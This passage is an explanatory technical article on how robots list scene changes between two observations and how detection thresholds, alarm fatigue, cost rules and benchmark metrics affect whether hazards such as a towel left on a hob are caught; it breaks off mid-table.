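# Detection thresholds, alarm fatigue and metrics for robot change reports

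## What a robot change report is and how it goes wrong

A robot change report is a list of the objects that appeared, disappeared, moved or altered between two observations of the same scene. A household robot can film a kitchen before and after it clears up a meal, then list the differences. A warehouse operator may want the same comparison after a shift change to confirm that every pallet is where it should be. Each item on the list is an entry. The person or AI model that reads the list and decides what needs action is the checker.

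The list matters for safety because a robot can finish its task and leave a danger behind. A hazardous change is one that could injure someone or damage property if left alone. Most changes are harmless, and many differences between two videos of a room don't reflect any change in the room. A detector that reports every difference will bury a hazardous change in a long list, but it may omit that change if it reports only the obvious differences.

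### From two observations to a list

A robot rarely films a room twice along the same path, so the two videos must first be aligned. *SceneDiff* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) feeds the frames of both videos to a model that reconstructs three-dimensional geometry from ordinary images. The reconstruction relies on things that haven't moved, such as walls and large furniture. It gives a depth for every pixel and a camera position for every frame, all in one coordinate system. The method then pairs each frame from the earlier video with frames from the later one that show much the same part of the room.

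Next, a segmentation model cuts every frame into regions that roughly correspond to objects. Each region receives a change score, a number for how strong the evidence is that the object changed. In SceneDiff the score is a weighted sum:

change score = 1.0 × depth difference + 0.5 × appearance difference + 0.1 × mismatch with the most similar region

For the depth difference, the method takes a point on an object in the earlier frame and computes how far that point should be from the later camera. If the later camera measures a greater distance, the object no longer blocks the view and is probably gone. If it measures a shorter distance, the cause could be a new object or something standing in front of the point. The method ignores such points and looks for additions by swapping the two videos. The appearance difference compares numerical descriptions of the same spot in both videos. The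 last term compares the object with the most similar region anywhere in the later frame, which still gives some information where the alignment is poor.

The threshold is the change score above which an object goes on the report. Its best value depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Wu and colleagues use an algorithm to derive it from the distribution of the scores. Their method then merges regions above the threshold into one object if they look alike and are close together in space. Finally, it labels the changed objects. If one in the earlier video closely resembles one in the later video, the method counts the pair as one moved object. It counts an object without a match as removed if it comes from the earlier video and as added if it comes from the later one.

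Other systems compute the score differently. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, keep a running probability for each mapped object that it persisted, that a similar object replaced it, or that it is gone. Their change score is the logarithm of the odds of change:

change score = log [ (P(replaced) + P(removed)) / P(persisted) ]

The score is zero when change and no change are equally likely, and it rises as more frames support a change. FOCUS has no label for movement, so a moved object appears as two entries, a removal at the old place and a new object at the new one, unless a further step joins them.

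### False entries, trivial entries and missed hazards

Suppose a robot has mapped 200 objects in a kitchen, and 10 of them change during its task. Nine of the changes are harmless or intended, such as plates put back in the cupboard. The tenth is a towel that the robot left on the hob, where it can catch fire.

A report on this kitchen can go wrong in three ways. It can contain a false entry, for an object that did not change, such as a kettle that looks different in evening light. It can contain a trivial entry, for a real change that is harmless or was part of the task, such as the plates. It can also omit the towel, which is the hazardous change.

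False entries are errors of perception. When the lighting changed strongly, SceneDiff wrongly marked pillows and a quilt as changed. An object that appears in only one of the videos can be mistaken for an addition or a removal, and vision-language models, which take images and text together, are very prone to this mistake. In *Is It Still There?*, Xie, Li and Meng (2026) gave such models pairs of frame sets cut from a single video, so that nothing could have changed between them. The models reported changes on 83% to 93% of the pairs. A real change can also cause false detections of others. Removing a box from a warehouse shelf exposes sides of the neighbouring boxes that the robot never mapped, and Xu and colleagues blame this for some of their system's false detections.

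Better sensing reduces these errors. Xie and colleagues used the reconstructed geometry to estimate where each suspect object should be in the other video, then used a model to check whether it was still there. Of the entries in their reports, 62% were real changes, compared with 34% for SceneDiff. The share of real changes found was about the same, at 60% against 58%.

Even with perfect perception, the kitchen report would list the plates, because they did move. All ten entries would be correct, but nine would be useless to someone looking for dangers.

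A list of warnings can be almost free of false entries and still be more than two-fifths trivial, as a study in software engineering found. *Evaluating Static Analysis Defect Warnings On Production Software* (Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues, 2007) describes a manual review of 379 warnings about a released version of Sun's Java platform. The warnings came from FindBugs, a program that searches Java code for likely mistakes. Only 5 were due to faulty analysis. Another 160 described defects that could not occur in practice or had little or no effect, 176 seemed to have some effect, and 38 were serious. The proportions will not carry over to robots, which make far more errors of perception, and the sorting relied on the judgement of a team that included one of the tool's creators.

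To leave out trivial entries, a robot needs to know its task and what could cause harm. In *Foundation-Model-Driven 3D Scene Graphs for Mobile Manipulation*, Maggio, Shaikewitz and colleagues (2026) restrict their robot to changes relevant to its work. They argue that a robot maintaining a workshop probably needs to track tools but may not need to know that papers moved on a workbench. Their system looks for changes only among the kinds of object that someone has already asked it to find. This shortens the report but can leave out important changes. If the kitchen robot's list of relevant objects covered only crockery and pans, it would never check the towel for changes. A rule that dropped every object the robot had moved would also leave out the towel.

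Whether a change is trivial depends on what the person already knows, so two changes that look the same to a camera can differ in importance. *StateScribe* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 33 blind and low-vision people about changes in familiar places, and one described falling over a chair left in the way. In the paper's later test of a phone system that announces changes, one of the nine participants suggested leaving out a newly appeared chair when the user's cane had already found it.

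Change reports miss hazards for several reasons, the most familiar being a strict threshold. Another is that the change score measures evidence of change, not harm. Wu and colleagues suspect that depth comparison alone cannot detect changes in flat or very small objects. A towel lying flat on a hob is close to that description, and it could easily score lower than a chair that moved half a metre.

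A lower threshold would bring back a towel with a weak score, but not a towel on a part of the hob that the camera never saw again. Some systems therefore have a separate answer for this case. Xie and colleagues let their model answer "unseen" when the place is out of view. *OASIS-Map* (Oh, Tao and colleagues, 2026) labels an object "unknown" until the robot has seen enough of the scene again. If the report leaves such objects out without comment, the checker will assume they are unchanged, so the report should include, alongside its entries, a short list of places that the robot did not recheck. Reports can also miss changes of state. SceneDiff covers objects that someone added, removed or moved, and leaves changes such as bread turning into toast to future work, so a hob left switched on would not appear either.

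### The basic measures

Every mapped object falls into one of four groups. A true positive is a changed object that the report lists, whether or not the change matters. A false positive, or false entry, is an unchanged object that the report lists. A false negative is a changed object that the report omits, and a true negative is an unchanged object that it omits. TP, FP, FN and TN are the numbers of objects in each group.

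Suppose the kitchen report lists the nine harmless changes and 19 unchanged objects but omits the towel. Then TP = 9, FP = 19, FN = 1 and TN = 171.

| Measure | Meaning | Fraction | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of entries that are real changes | TP / (TP + FP) | 9/28 = 32% |
| Recall | Share of real changes that appear on the report | TP / (TP + FN) | 9/10 = 90% |
| Hazard recall | Share of hazardous changes that appear on the report | reported hazardous changes / all hazardous changes | 0/1 = 0% |
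| False-positive rate | Share of unchanged objects wrongly reported as changed | FP / (FP + TN) | 19/190 = 10% |
| Base rate of change | Share of all objects that changed | (TP + FN) / all objects | 10/200 = 5% |
| Base rate of hazard | Share of all objects with a hazardous change | all hazardous changes / all objects | 1/200 = 0.5% |

This report has a recall of 90%, but it missed the towel, the only thing that could start a fire. A report that listed only the towel would have a recall of just 10% but be much better for safety. Precision has a similar flaw, since it counts the plates as successes. Hazard recall avoids both problems, but someone must decide beforehand which changes are hazardous. The closest existing measure is the recall used in *HomeSafeBench* (2025), a benchmark in which an AI agent inspects simulated homes. It is the share of true hazards that the agent lists, and these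 need not be recent changes. With one hazard per kitchen, a single report's hazard recall can only be 0% or 100%, so a useful estimate requires many tasks.

Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false entries, because unchanged objects are so numerous. Xu and colleagues sent a simulated robot back through two warehouses in which nothing had changed, so every reported change was false. FOCUS flagged 3.2% of the objects in the large warehouse and 10.3% in the small one. An older method that judges each object from a single frame flagged 55.9% in the small one. Applied to the 190 unchanged objects in the kitchen, these rates would give about 6, 20 and 106 false entries, against ten real changes. The count also depends on what qualifies as one object, so benchmarks need rules for matching entries to objects. Maggio and colleagues found that their system sometimes mistook a large piece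 of furniture for several objects and reported false changes as a result.

### Who reads the report, and why it is not an alarm

The reader of the report may be the householder or a remote operator who looks after many robots, and either has limited attention. Researchers have studied alarm fatigue in hospitals, where people respond to alarms more slowly or less often after being exposed to many that needed no response.

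An AI model can easily get through 28 entries, so the main doubt is whether it recognises that a towel on a hob is dangerous and acts on this. A similar task in *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI models that control robots, tests whether a robot stops and reports a hazard that it caused itself during an earlier task.

Much of the evidence on how people cope with bad warnings concerns alarms, which interrupt people, usually about one event at a time. A change report arrives once, after the task, and the checker can read it as a whole. Software can put anything on or near the hob first and group nine plates into one line.

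Google has used automatic checks on program code that stop a developer's build and others that appear as comments during code review. In *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018) call a warning an "effective false positive" if the developer took no positive action after seeing it. This includes wrong warnings as well as correct ones that the developer did not understand or that seemed unimportant. The closest term in the study of alarms is the nonactionable alarm, which needs no response because it is false or because it is true but unimportant. Checks that stop a build are allowed no effective false positives. Checks that appear during code review, when developers expect imperfect feedback, are allowed up to 10%. These limits are company policy, not experimental results, and an overlooked code comment is seldom as urgent as a towel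 on a hob. Still, they suggest that a higher share of useless warnings is acceptable in a list than in interruptions.

A list can also go unread. In its first attempt with FindBugs, Google put the warnings on a dashboard, which developers hardly used because it was outside their normal routine and mixed old problems with new ones.

Waiting until the end of the task to report gives the robot time to correct itself. In an example from Oh and colleagues, a car first appears to have vanished, but the system later recognises it in another place. An alarm would have sounded for a missing car, whereas a report compiled afterwards can simply list the car as moved. The report can also merge repeated detections. Chang and colleagues prompted a general AI model once per second to find changes in recordings that contained 291 real changes. It made 1,558 predictions, of which 437 were correct, but 233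 of those were repeats. Merging the repeats would shorten the list but still leave 1,121 wrong predictions.

The delay is a problem when the danger is immediate. If the hob is hot, the towel may catch fire before the robot finishes the task and compiles its report, so such a hazard still needs an alarm. A list also doesn't prompt the checker again if they skip an entry on their only reading, whereas an alarm can keep sounding until somebody responds.

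## How theory sets the threshold

A change score rarely separates changed objects cleanly from unchanged ones. An unchanged kettle in evening light can score higher than a towel newly left flat on a hob, so any threshold low enough to include the towel also includes the kettle. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off between missed changes and false alarms mathematically. Engineers developed it for electronic signals in the 1950s, and psychologists and doctors later adopted it. It gives a best threshold if we know how common hazards are and how bad each kind of error is.

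### Two overlapping distributions

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains the theory with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually goes with high pressure inside the eye. In the paper's illustration, healthy eyes have pressures between 0 and 40 units and diseased eyes between 10 and 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at every reading of 30 or more will miss some cases and misdiagnose some healthy patients. Lowering the threshold to 20 catches more cases but also misdiagnoses more healthy patients.

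Change scores behave in the same way. Unchanged objects mostly score low and changed objects mostly score high, but the two distributions overlap. The false-positive rate is the fraction of unchanged objects that score above the threshold, and recall is the fraction of changed objects that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. To improve one without worsening the other, the robot needs a detector whose distributions overlap less.

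A detector's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. It runs from (0, 0), where the report is empty, to (1, 1), where the report lists every object. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen changed object scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

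The ROC curve shows whether two results reflect different skill or only different thresholds. In a mammography example from Swets and colleagues, a strict threshold finds 80% of cancers with a false-positive rate of 20%, and a lenient one finds 95% with a rate of 50%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, both points lie on almost the same ROC curve, so the two results reflect nearly the same ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue.

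The slope of the curve at any point equals the likelihood ratio at that threshold, which in the glaucoma illustration is the height of the diseased hump divided by the height of the healthy one. The ratio is about 2 at a pressure of 30, because that reading is about twice as common among diseased eyes as among healthy ones, and about one half at a pressure of 20.

For a safety report, the two groups that matter are hazardous changes and everything else. The best threshold is the score at which the likelihood ratio between them equals

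[P(not hazardous) / P(hazardous)] × [cost of a needless entry / cost of a miss]

Each cost here is how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one for the same object. The threshold rises as hazards become rarer and falls as the cost of a miss increases.

The base rate can greatly change the best threshold. Swets and colleagues describe HIV blood tests whose manufacturers set the thresholds when the tests were used to screen donated blood. Clinics then used the same thresholds on groups in which the estimated number of infected people ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best threshold, expressed as a likelihood ratio, falls from about 3,000 in the group with the fewest infections to nearly 1 in the group with the most. Likewise, a robot's threshold that suits a kitchen after a dinner party will be too lenient for a spare room where hardly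 anything moves.

### The cost rule for one entry

For a single object the formula reduces to a simple comparison. Let *r* be the cost of reviewing one entry, *L* the loss to expect if a hazardous change stays in place, and *p* the probability that this object is a hazardous change. Listing the object costs *r*. Leaving it out costs *L* with probability *p*, or *pL* on average. The robot should therefore list the object when *r* is less than *pL*, that is, when

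p > r / L

Weather forecasters use the same rule to decide when to issue a warning. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's shepherd boy. When he cries wolf, six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, for a total of $60. A wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs the village $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 60/600, or 10%. He could then serve the village well even if as many as nine in ten of his cries were false.

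In computer security, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses a slightly different threshold, the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a miss. If a miss is ten times as costly as a false alarm, this gives 9.1% instead of 10%. The result is lower because the formula leaves out the time an analyst spends on a correct alert. The difference nearly disappears when misses are very costly.

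Suppose that missing a hazard in the kitchen is as bad as having to do 500 reviews. The rule then lists anything with more than a 0.2% chance of being a hazardous change. In this example one object in 200 is hazardous, so an object the robot has no evidence about already has a 0.5% chance. Taken literally, the rule produces long lists, because each object stays on the report until the evidence against a hazard reaches about 2.5 to 1.

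It also assumes that each review takes the same effort however many entries there are, and that the checker recognises and removes every hazard in the report. Both assumptions are less plausible when the list is long.

### Chance of change and chance of harm

No change detector measures *p* directly. An object is a hazardous change only if it changed and the change is dangerous, so

p = P(change) × P(hazard given change)

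The detector supplies the first factor. The second depends on what the object is, where it is now and what is near it. The example below applies the 0.2% threshold to four objects in the kitchen, using invented probabilities.

| Object | P(change) | P(hazard given change) | p | On the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towel, possibly on the hob | 10% | 20% | 2% | Yes |
| Knife, possibly near the counter's edge | 50% | 2% | 1% | Yes |
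| Kettle that looks different in evening light | 30% | 0.1% | 0.03% | No |
| Plate back in the cupboard | 99% | 0.01% | 0.01% | No |

The towel goes on the list even though it probably hasn't moved, while the plate stays off even though it almost certainly has. No single threshold on the change score could produce this result, so the threshold has to vary with the object. An object should be listed when its probability of change reaches *r/L* divided by the chance of hazard given change. This threshold is 1% for the towel and 200% for the kettle. Since a probability can't exceed 100%, the kettle is never listed.

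FOCUS could apply this directly because its change score is already a form of probability. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1% corresponds to a score of about −4.6. Anyone using SceneDiff must first convert its score into a probability.

Even a score that looks like a probability may need correction. A score is calibrated if, among all objects given a 10% chance of change, about 10% did change. Without calibration, an object scored at a 1% threshold could actually have a 0.1% or 5% chance of change. Chowdhury and Tanvir tested calibrated scores with a cost-based threshold on a public set of network traffic. This combination cut the total cost of errors by orders of magnitude compared with uncalibrated scores and a threshold of 70%. They changed the scores and the threshold together, so we can't tell how much calibration contributed, and they used simulated decision rules instead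 of analysts. Calibration requires recorded scenes in which the true changes are known.

### A fixed budget for false alarms

Designers who do not want to put a number on the harm from a fire can use the Neyman-Pearson approach, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. The designer chooses the highest acceptable false-positive rate, then uses the threshold that gives the greatest recall within that limit. Ranking objects by likelihood ratio is optimal here too, and the two approaches differ only in where they set the threshold on that ranking.

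In the kitchen, a budget of six false entries per report allows a false-positive rate of 6/190, or 3.2%. Entries about the plates don't count against this budget, because the plates did change. To limit trivial entries as well, the designer has to count every object without a hazardous change as a negative, and rank objects by evidence of hazard instead of evidence of change.

In *Evidence of Absence*, Xu and Sankar (2026) use the approach in a car that uses microphones to detect vehicles hidden behind a blind corner. They cut the sound into short windows and limit the share of hazard-free windows that may trigger a warning. Limits of 1%, 2% and 5% led to 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour. The system detected 88% of the hidden vehicles with the 2% limit and 93% with the 5% limit. The hourly figures are rough because the hazard-free recordings total only about six minutes. The 95% interval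 around 107 runs from 19 to 214.

Even a 2% limit allowed almost two false alarms a minute. Designers of change reports should therefore state the false-alarm budget as entries per report, because that is what the checker experiences, and calculate the rate from it.

Limiting false alarms does not guarantee a minimum recall. With the microphones on a moving car, the same 2% setting detected only 29% of the hidden vehicles. A team that checked its robot's reports only for false entries could miss a large drop in recall like this.

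### The base-rate problem

The best-known argument about rare events and false alarms comes from computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considers software that monitors a network for intrusions. He imagines a small site that logs a million records a day. Each event produces ten records, so the site has 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions.

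Suppose the software catches both intrusions and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. It will raise about one false alarm a day, so two-thirds of its alarms will be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it will raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms will be real. Recall affects this share much less. If the software catches 70% of intrusions instead of all of them, the share of real alarms at the 1 in 100,000 rate falls only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system. When he compared published test results with his requirement, several detectors had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, though a few came close.

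The fallacy in his title is judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test and forgetting how rare the event is. His introductory example is a 99% accurate medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

Axelsson had no measured frequency of intrusions, so he assumed one. He also assumed that operators lose faith when half of all alarms are false, drawing on studies of plant control because nobody had run such experiments in computer security. False alarms remain a problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

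For changes in general, the kitchen is an easier case because one in 20 objects changes, which makes changes 2,500 times as common as Axelsson's intrusions. If a detector had perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 10%, a third of the changes it reported would be real.

The example assumes a hazard in every kitchen, but a competent robot might leave one after only one task in 50. The base rate is then one object in 10,000, the same as for the disease Axelsson describes. With 29 entries per report, the checker would read 1,450 entries for each hazard. A detector that made no false entries would reduce this to 500, because the ten real changes would still appear after every task. Better perception can therefore shorten the reading by a factor of three at most, and any further reduction has to come from judging which changes are dangerous.

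A second check helps, but most confirmed alarms may still be false. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate for HIV testing at a company where about 3 in 1,000 employees carry the virus. An employee who tested positive on both the best screening test and the best confirmatory test had only a 13% chance of being infected. A second look at the towel helps a robot even less if it looks both times in the same bad light.

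### Two settings for the kitchen

Suppose the kitchen robot's designer can choose between two settings. The false-positive rates are close to FOCUS's in two unchanged warehouses, and the recall figures are invented.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 3.2% |
| Real changes listed | 10 | 7 |
| False entries | 19 | 6 |
| Total entries | 29 | 13 |
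| Precision | 34% | 54% |

Assume for now that each setting catches the hazardous change at the same rate as any other change. Setting A always lists the towel, and setting B lists it 70% of the time. The expected costs are then

A: 29r

B: 13r + 0.3L

Setting A requires 16 more reviews and avoids a 30% chance of a miss. It is the better choice when 0.3*L* exceeds 16*r*, or when a miss is more than about 53 times as bad as a review. If an entry takes ten seconds to check, 53 reviews take about nine minutes. Most people would accept nine minutes of reading to avoid one towel left on a hob, so on these assumptions setting A is clearly better. A designer who chooses setting B to stay within a limit of six false entries is in effect treating a missed hazard as less serious than nine minutes of reviewing.

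Setting A's list as a whole is more precise than the entries that its lower threshold adds. Of those 16 entries, 13 are false and three are real, a precision of 19%, against 54% for the entries that both settings share. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) found the same pattern when it tested a hospital alerting method on past patient records. About 66% of the alerts with strong scores were correct, but only 25% of those with weak scores were. The choice of threshold should depend on the entries at the margin, since changing the threshold adds or removes only those.

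### When a longer list gets less attention

The analysis so far has assumed that the checker notices every hazard on the list. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied signal detection theory to the more realistic arrangement in which an automatic monitor alerts a human one. Both monitors then have to detect a hazard, and the automatic monitor's output can affect how well the human monitor works.

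Let *a*(*n*) be the chance that the checker notices a hazardous entry on a list of *n* entries. Setting A leads to the discovery of the towel with probability *a*(29), and setting B with probability 0.7 × *a*(13). Setting A therefore catches more hazards only if

a(29) / a(13) > 0.7

If the checker notices 95% of hazardous entries on the short list, they must notice more than 66.5% on the long one for the long list to catch more hazards. Just above that limit, the few extra catches may not justify the extra reading. If the checker notices 85% on the long list, setting A is better when a miss is more than about 86 times as bad as a review. At 70%, a miss must be more than about 455 times as bad. Below 66.5%, setting B is better however bad a miss is. In that case, a worse miss strengthens the case for the higher threshold, which is the opposite of what the simple cost rule implies.

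Roulston and Smith found the same reversal for weather warnings. In their model, a user acts on a warning with probability *q*, which falls as the share of false alarms rises. They first assume that every forecast probability is equally common and that *q* equals the warning threshold. The best threshold is then 58% when protection is very cheap compared with the loss, whereas the simple rule would set it close to zero. In a milder case, where protection costs 1% of the loss and users are only slightly intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold is about 30%. This threshold cuts the expected cost by more than half compared with a threshold of 1%.

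Raising the threshold reduced the expected cost by less than 5% when confident forecasts were rare and users were very intolerant. Those users responded only to near-certain warnings, which the forecaster could seldom issue. A household robot may well be in this position, because it will rarely be sure that a change is dangerous. If its user has already lost patience, a stricter threshold will not help much.

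Their model concerns trust that users lose over many warnings, whereas *a*(*n*) describes attention to one list. The same checker could experience both effects. A report full of correct but trivial entries might wear out attention without damaging trust, and a short report that is usually wrong might damage trust without wearing out attention. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes reviewers who received thousands of alerts a day, gave up on them and went back to inspecting the data by hand. That case is too extreme to show much about the difference between 13 entries and 29, which only experiments can measure.

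The order of the entries may matter as much as their number. If the software sorts by the probability of hazard, the towel appears near the top and setting A's extra entries appear below it, where they do little harm. If it sorts by change score, a towel reported only at the lower threshold will appear near the bottom, which a tired reader is least likely to reach.

### What is hard to know

The figure of 53 reviews depends on several quantities that a designer can only estimate. The table varies the kitchen example and shows how many reviews a miss must outweigh for setting A to be the better choice.

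| Assumption | Break-even cost of a miss |
|---|---|
| Original example | 53 |
| Setting A finds 86% of changes instead of all | about 90 |
| A lists 50% of hazards and B lists 30% | 80 |
| Only one task in 50 leaves a hazard | about 2,650 |
| One task in 50 leaves a hazard, and A finds 86% | about 4,500 |
| Checker notices 95% on the short list and 85% on the long one | 86 |
| Checker notices 95% on the short list and 60% on the long one | None: B is always better |

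Assuming perfect recall favors setting A. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with setting B's performance would reach only 86% recall at a 10% false-positive rate. For setting A to catch more hazards than setting B, the checker would then have to keep more than 81% of their attention on the longer list, instead of 70%.

The assumption that hazards are as easy to detect as other changes is also doubtful, since a flat towel gives weak depth evidence. The benefit of the lower threshold depends on how much it raises hazard recall. It improves safety a great deal if most hazards have scores between the two thresholds, but if neither setting can detect flat objects, it gives people more to read without improving safety.

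How often the robot leaves a hazard has the largest effect in the table, but it is difficult to measure because hazards are rare. The cost of a miss is no easier to measure. If one towel in 100 left on a hob causes a fire, and a fire costs £20,000 on average, the expected loss is £200 per towel. Ten seconds of a checker's time at £18 an hour costs 5p, so a miss costs as much as 4,000 reviews. That justifies setting A if one task in 50 leaves a hazard and recall is perfect, but not if recall is 86%. A small error in any of these guesses would change the decision.

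Setting a threshold is still difficult when it is left to each user. Swets and colleagues describe a US Air Force study from the 1970s that took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases for technicians to inspect for cracks. Of the technicians, 121 used ultrasound and 133 used eddy currents, which are electric currents induced in the metal and disturbed by flaws. They had no common threshold, and their false-positive rates ran from zero to almost 100%, which means some reported cracks in nearly every specimen that had none.

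People set thresholds somewhat better when they can see what a setting will produce. In two experiments reported in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues asked participants to set the threshold of a device that flagged faulty products. Everyone knew how common faults were and the gain or loss from each outcome. Some also saw the device's hit and false-alarm rates, and others saw how likely a product was to be faulty when the device flagged it and when it did not. No group found the best threshold, but those who saw the chances of a fault came closest. A householder choosing between the two kitchen settings would probably learn more from a preview of 29 entries, 19 of them false, than from a false-positive rate of 10%.

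## What benchmark tests count and what errors they find

The recall figures used to choose between the two kitchen settings were invented. Real figures come mainly from benchmark tests, in which researchers film or simulate a scene before and after a change, label what changed, and compare a system's output with the labels. The results depend on both the detector and the researchers' rule for matching entries in the report to labelled changes. The same report can have a recall of 100% under one rule and 0% under another.

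### When an entry matches a real change

SceneDiff scores entries by comparing masks, where a mask is the area an object covers in the video frames. The overlap of two masks is the number of pixels in both divided by the number in at least one. Wu and colleagues calculate the overlap across the frames of both videos together, and count an entry as correct if its overlap with a labelled object exceeds 0.5.

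Suppose the towel on the hob covers 1,000 pixels, and the detector marks 800 of them along with 700 pixels of the pan next to it. The two masks share 800 pixels and together cover 1,700, so the overlap is 0.47. The test counts this as a false entry and a missed towel, although anyone who saw the marked picture would know where to look. Perfect outlines also fail if the detector finds the towel in only four of the ten frames that show it, because the overlap across all ten is then about 0.4.

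FOCUS divides space into small cubes called voxels. Xu and colleagues assign each detection to the labelled object that contains most of its voxels, and count it as correct if that object changed. The detection doesn't have to cover much of the object, so detecting one corner of a missing pallet is enough. A detection that merges two neighbouring boxes can match only one of them.

When Maggio and colleagues test FOUND-IT++, their workshop robot's mapping system, they count an entry for a new object as correct if it lies within 1 metre of the object's centroid, the average position of its points. That is a loose standard for a kitchen. If the towel were on the hob, an entry that put it on the worktop half a metre away would pass, even though a towel on the worktop is harmless and the entry would therefore miss the danger.

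The rules differ most for large objects. Suppose a sofa 2.4 metres long changes, and the detector reports it as three equal pieces.

- **Mask overlap:** each piece covers only a third of the sofa, so the report has three false entries and one missed change. Precision and recall are both 0%.
- **Majority of voxels:** all three pieces belong to an object that changed, so recall is 100%. Precision is also 100%, because only detections on unchanged objects, or on no labelled object, count as false.
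- **Distance:** the centre of each piece is at most 0.8 metres from the centre of the sofa, so all three are close enough. The score then depends on whether several entries may match one object.

The checker reads the same three lines in every case. For a change report, it would make sense to count the sofa as found and count the two extra lines separately, as repeats that take time to read.

### Moves and swaps

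SceneDiff counts a chair that moves across a room as one change. *Where Did I Leave My Glasses?* (Bogenberger, Harrison and colleagues, 2025), which describes a robot that keeps its map of a building up to date, counts a moved object as both an addition and a removal, so a robot that finds one moved chair can score two successes. The FOCUS benchmark has no moved objects, only ones that someone removed, replaced or altered.

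Under SceneDiff's rule, a detector can find a moved object in both videos and still get no credit. If it finds a moved chair in both but doesn't recognise it as the same chair, it reports a removal and an addition, each covering the chair in only one video. If the chair takes up about the same number of pixels in both videos, neither entry can have an overlap much above 0.5, even with perfect outlines. Both entries are useful, but the benchmark then counts them as false and the move as missed.

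Detectors often fail to recognise the same object from one scan of a room to the next. In a test by Oh and colleagues, OASIS-Map correctly linked half of the 12 objects that had moved and 38% of the 13 that had stayed in place.

Some changes can't be recovered from the images. Wu and colleagues give the example of a row of identical cans. If someone removes the second can and puts the third in its place, the scene looks exactly as if only the third can had moved. The labels list two moved cans, but the images contain evidence of only one.

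### Changes the robot was not there to see

Recall also depends on which changes the researchers include in the total. In *COOL*, Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026) describe an office robot that learns who owns which objects and chooses which rooms to watch. They tested its choices on 15 synthetic records of office life. The changes in these records were objects or people appearing or disappearing, and people starting a different activity. They calculated recall using only the changes that happened while the robot was in the room.

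On this measure, COOL had a recall of 85% and a precision of 86%. The robot was present for an average of 63 changes per record and did not observe about 400 episodes of change. If the two counts use the same unit, it noticed about 54 of 463 changes, or 12%.

A robot can even score higher when it sees less. Huber and colleagues also tried a version that always moved on to the most promising room. It left only 107 episodes unobserved, but its F1, a single score that combines precision and recall, was 76%, against 85% for the standard version. To cover more, the robot changed rooms 105 times instead of 30. Another strategy, which mostly stayed in one busy room, had the highest precision, 93%, but left 818 episodes unobserved.

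A household robot has the same problem on a smaller scale if it never films the hob again. Recall for a change report should therefore be measured against every change in the area the report is supposed to cover. A second figure can give the share of that area the robot rechecked, so that readers can tell poor detection from poor coverage.

OASIS-Map handles partial views by labelling an object new or gone only if the other visit covered more than half of its volume. Oh and colleagues compared it with an adapted older system that treats every unmatched object as new or gone, even if it was just out of view. OASIS-Map had an F1 of 59% on appearances and disappearances in a car park, compared with 28% for the older system.

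### Average precision

Precision and recall describe one report made at one threshold. Many benchmarks instead publish average precision, which describes how well the detector ranks its entries. The calculation has three steps:

1. Sort the entries by score, with the highest first.
2. At each correct entry, calculate the precision of the list down to that point.
3. Add up these precisions and divide by the number of real changes, including any that the detector never found.

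Suppose a scene has four real changes, and the detector produces six entries.

| Position | Correct? | Precision down to here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1/1 = 100% |
| 2 | No | |
| 3 | Yes | 2/3 = 67% |
| 4 | No | |
| 5 | No | |
| 6 | Yes | 3/6 = 50% |

The fourth change is missing from the list, so it contributes zero. Average precision is (100% + 67% + 50% + 0%) / 4 = 54%. Some benchmarks smooth the precisions before averaging them, which changes the result slightly.

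Very different reports can have the same average precision. Suppose there are four real changes. A detector that lists only one entry, which is correct, scores 100% / 4 = 25%. A detector that lists 16 entries, with the correct ones at positions 4, 8, 12 and 16, has a precision of 25% at each of those positions, so it also scores 25%. The short report has no false entries but omits three of the four changes, while the long one contains all four among 12 false entries. If one of the changes is the towel on the hob, the long report includes it and the short one probably doesn't.

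False entries below the last correct one also don't affect average precision. The second detector could add 100 more false entries to the end of its list without lowering its score, although somebody would have to read them.

SceneDiff discards everything below its threshold before it ranks the rest, so the threshold affects its average precision. But a designer who knows only the average precision can't tell how long the reports will be, how many changes they will miss, or what would happen at another threshold.

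### Results on SceneDiff

The SceneDiff benchmark contains 350 pairs of videos from 50 scenes, with 1,009 changed objects. Seven people filmed 200 of the pairs in varied everyday places and were told to change up to eight objects between videos. The other 150 pairs come from recordings of cooking, filmed from the cook's point of view. Wu and colleagues set aside 100 pairs for tuning and tested on the other 250.

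Their own method had these average precisions, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| What counts as correct | Varied scenes | Kitchens |
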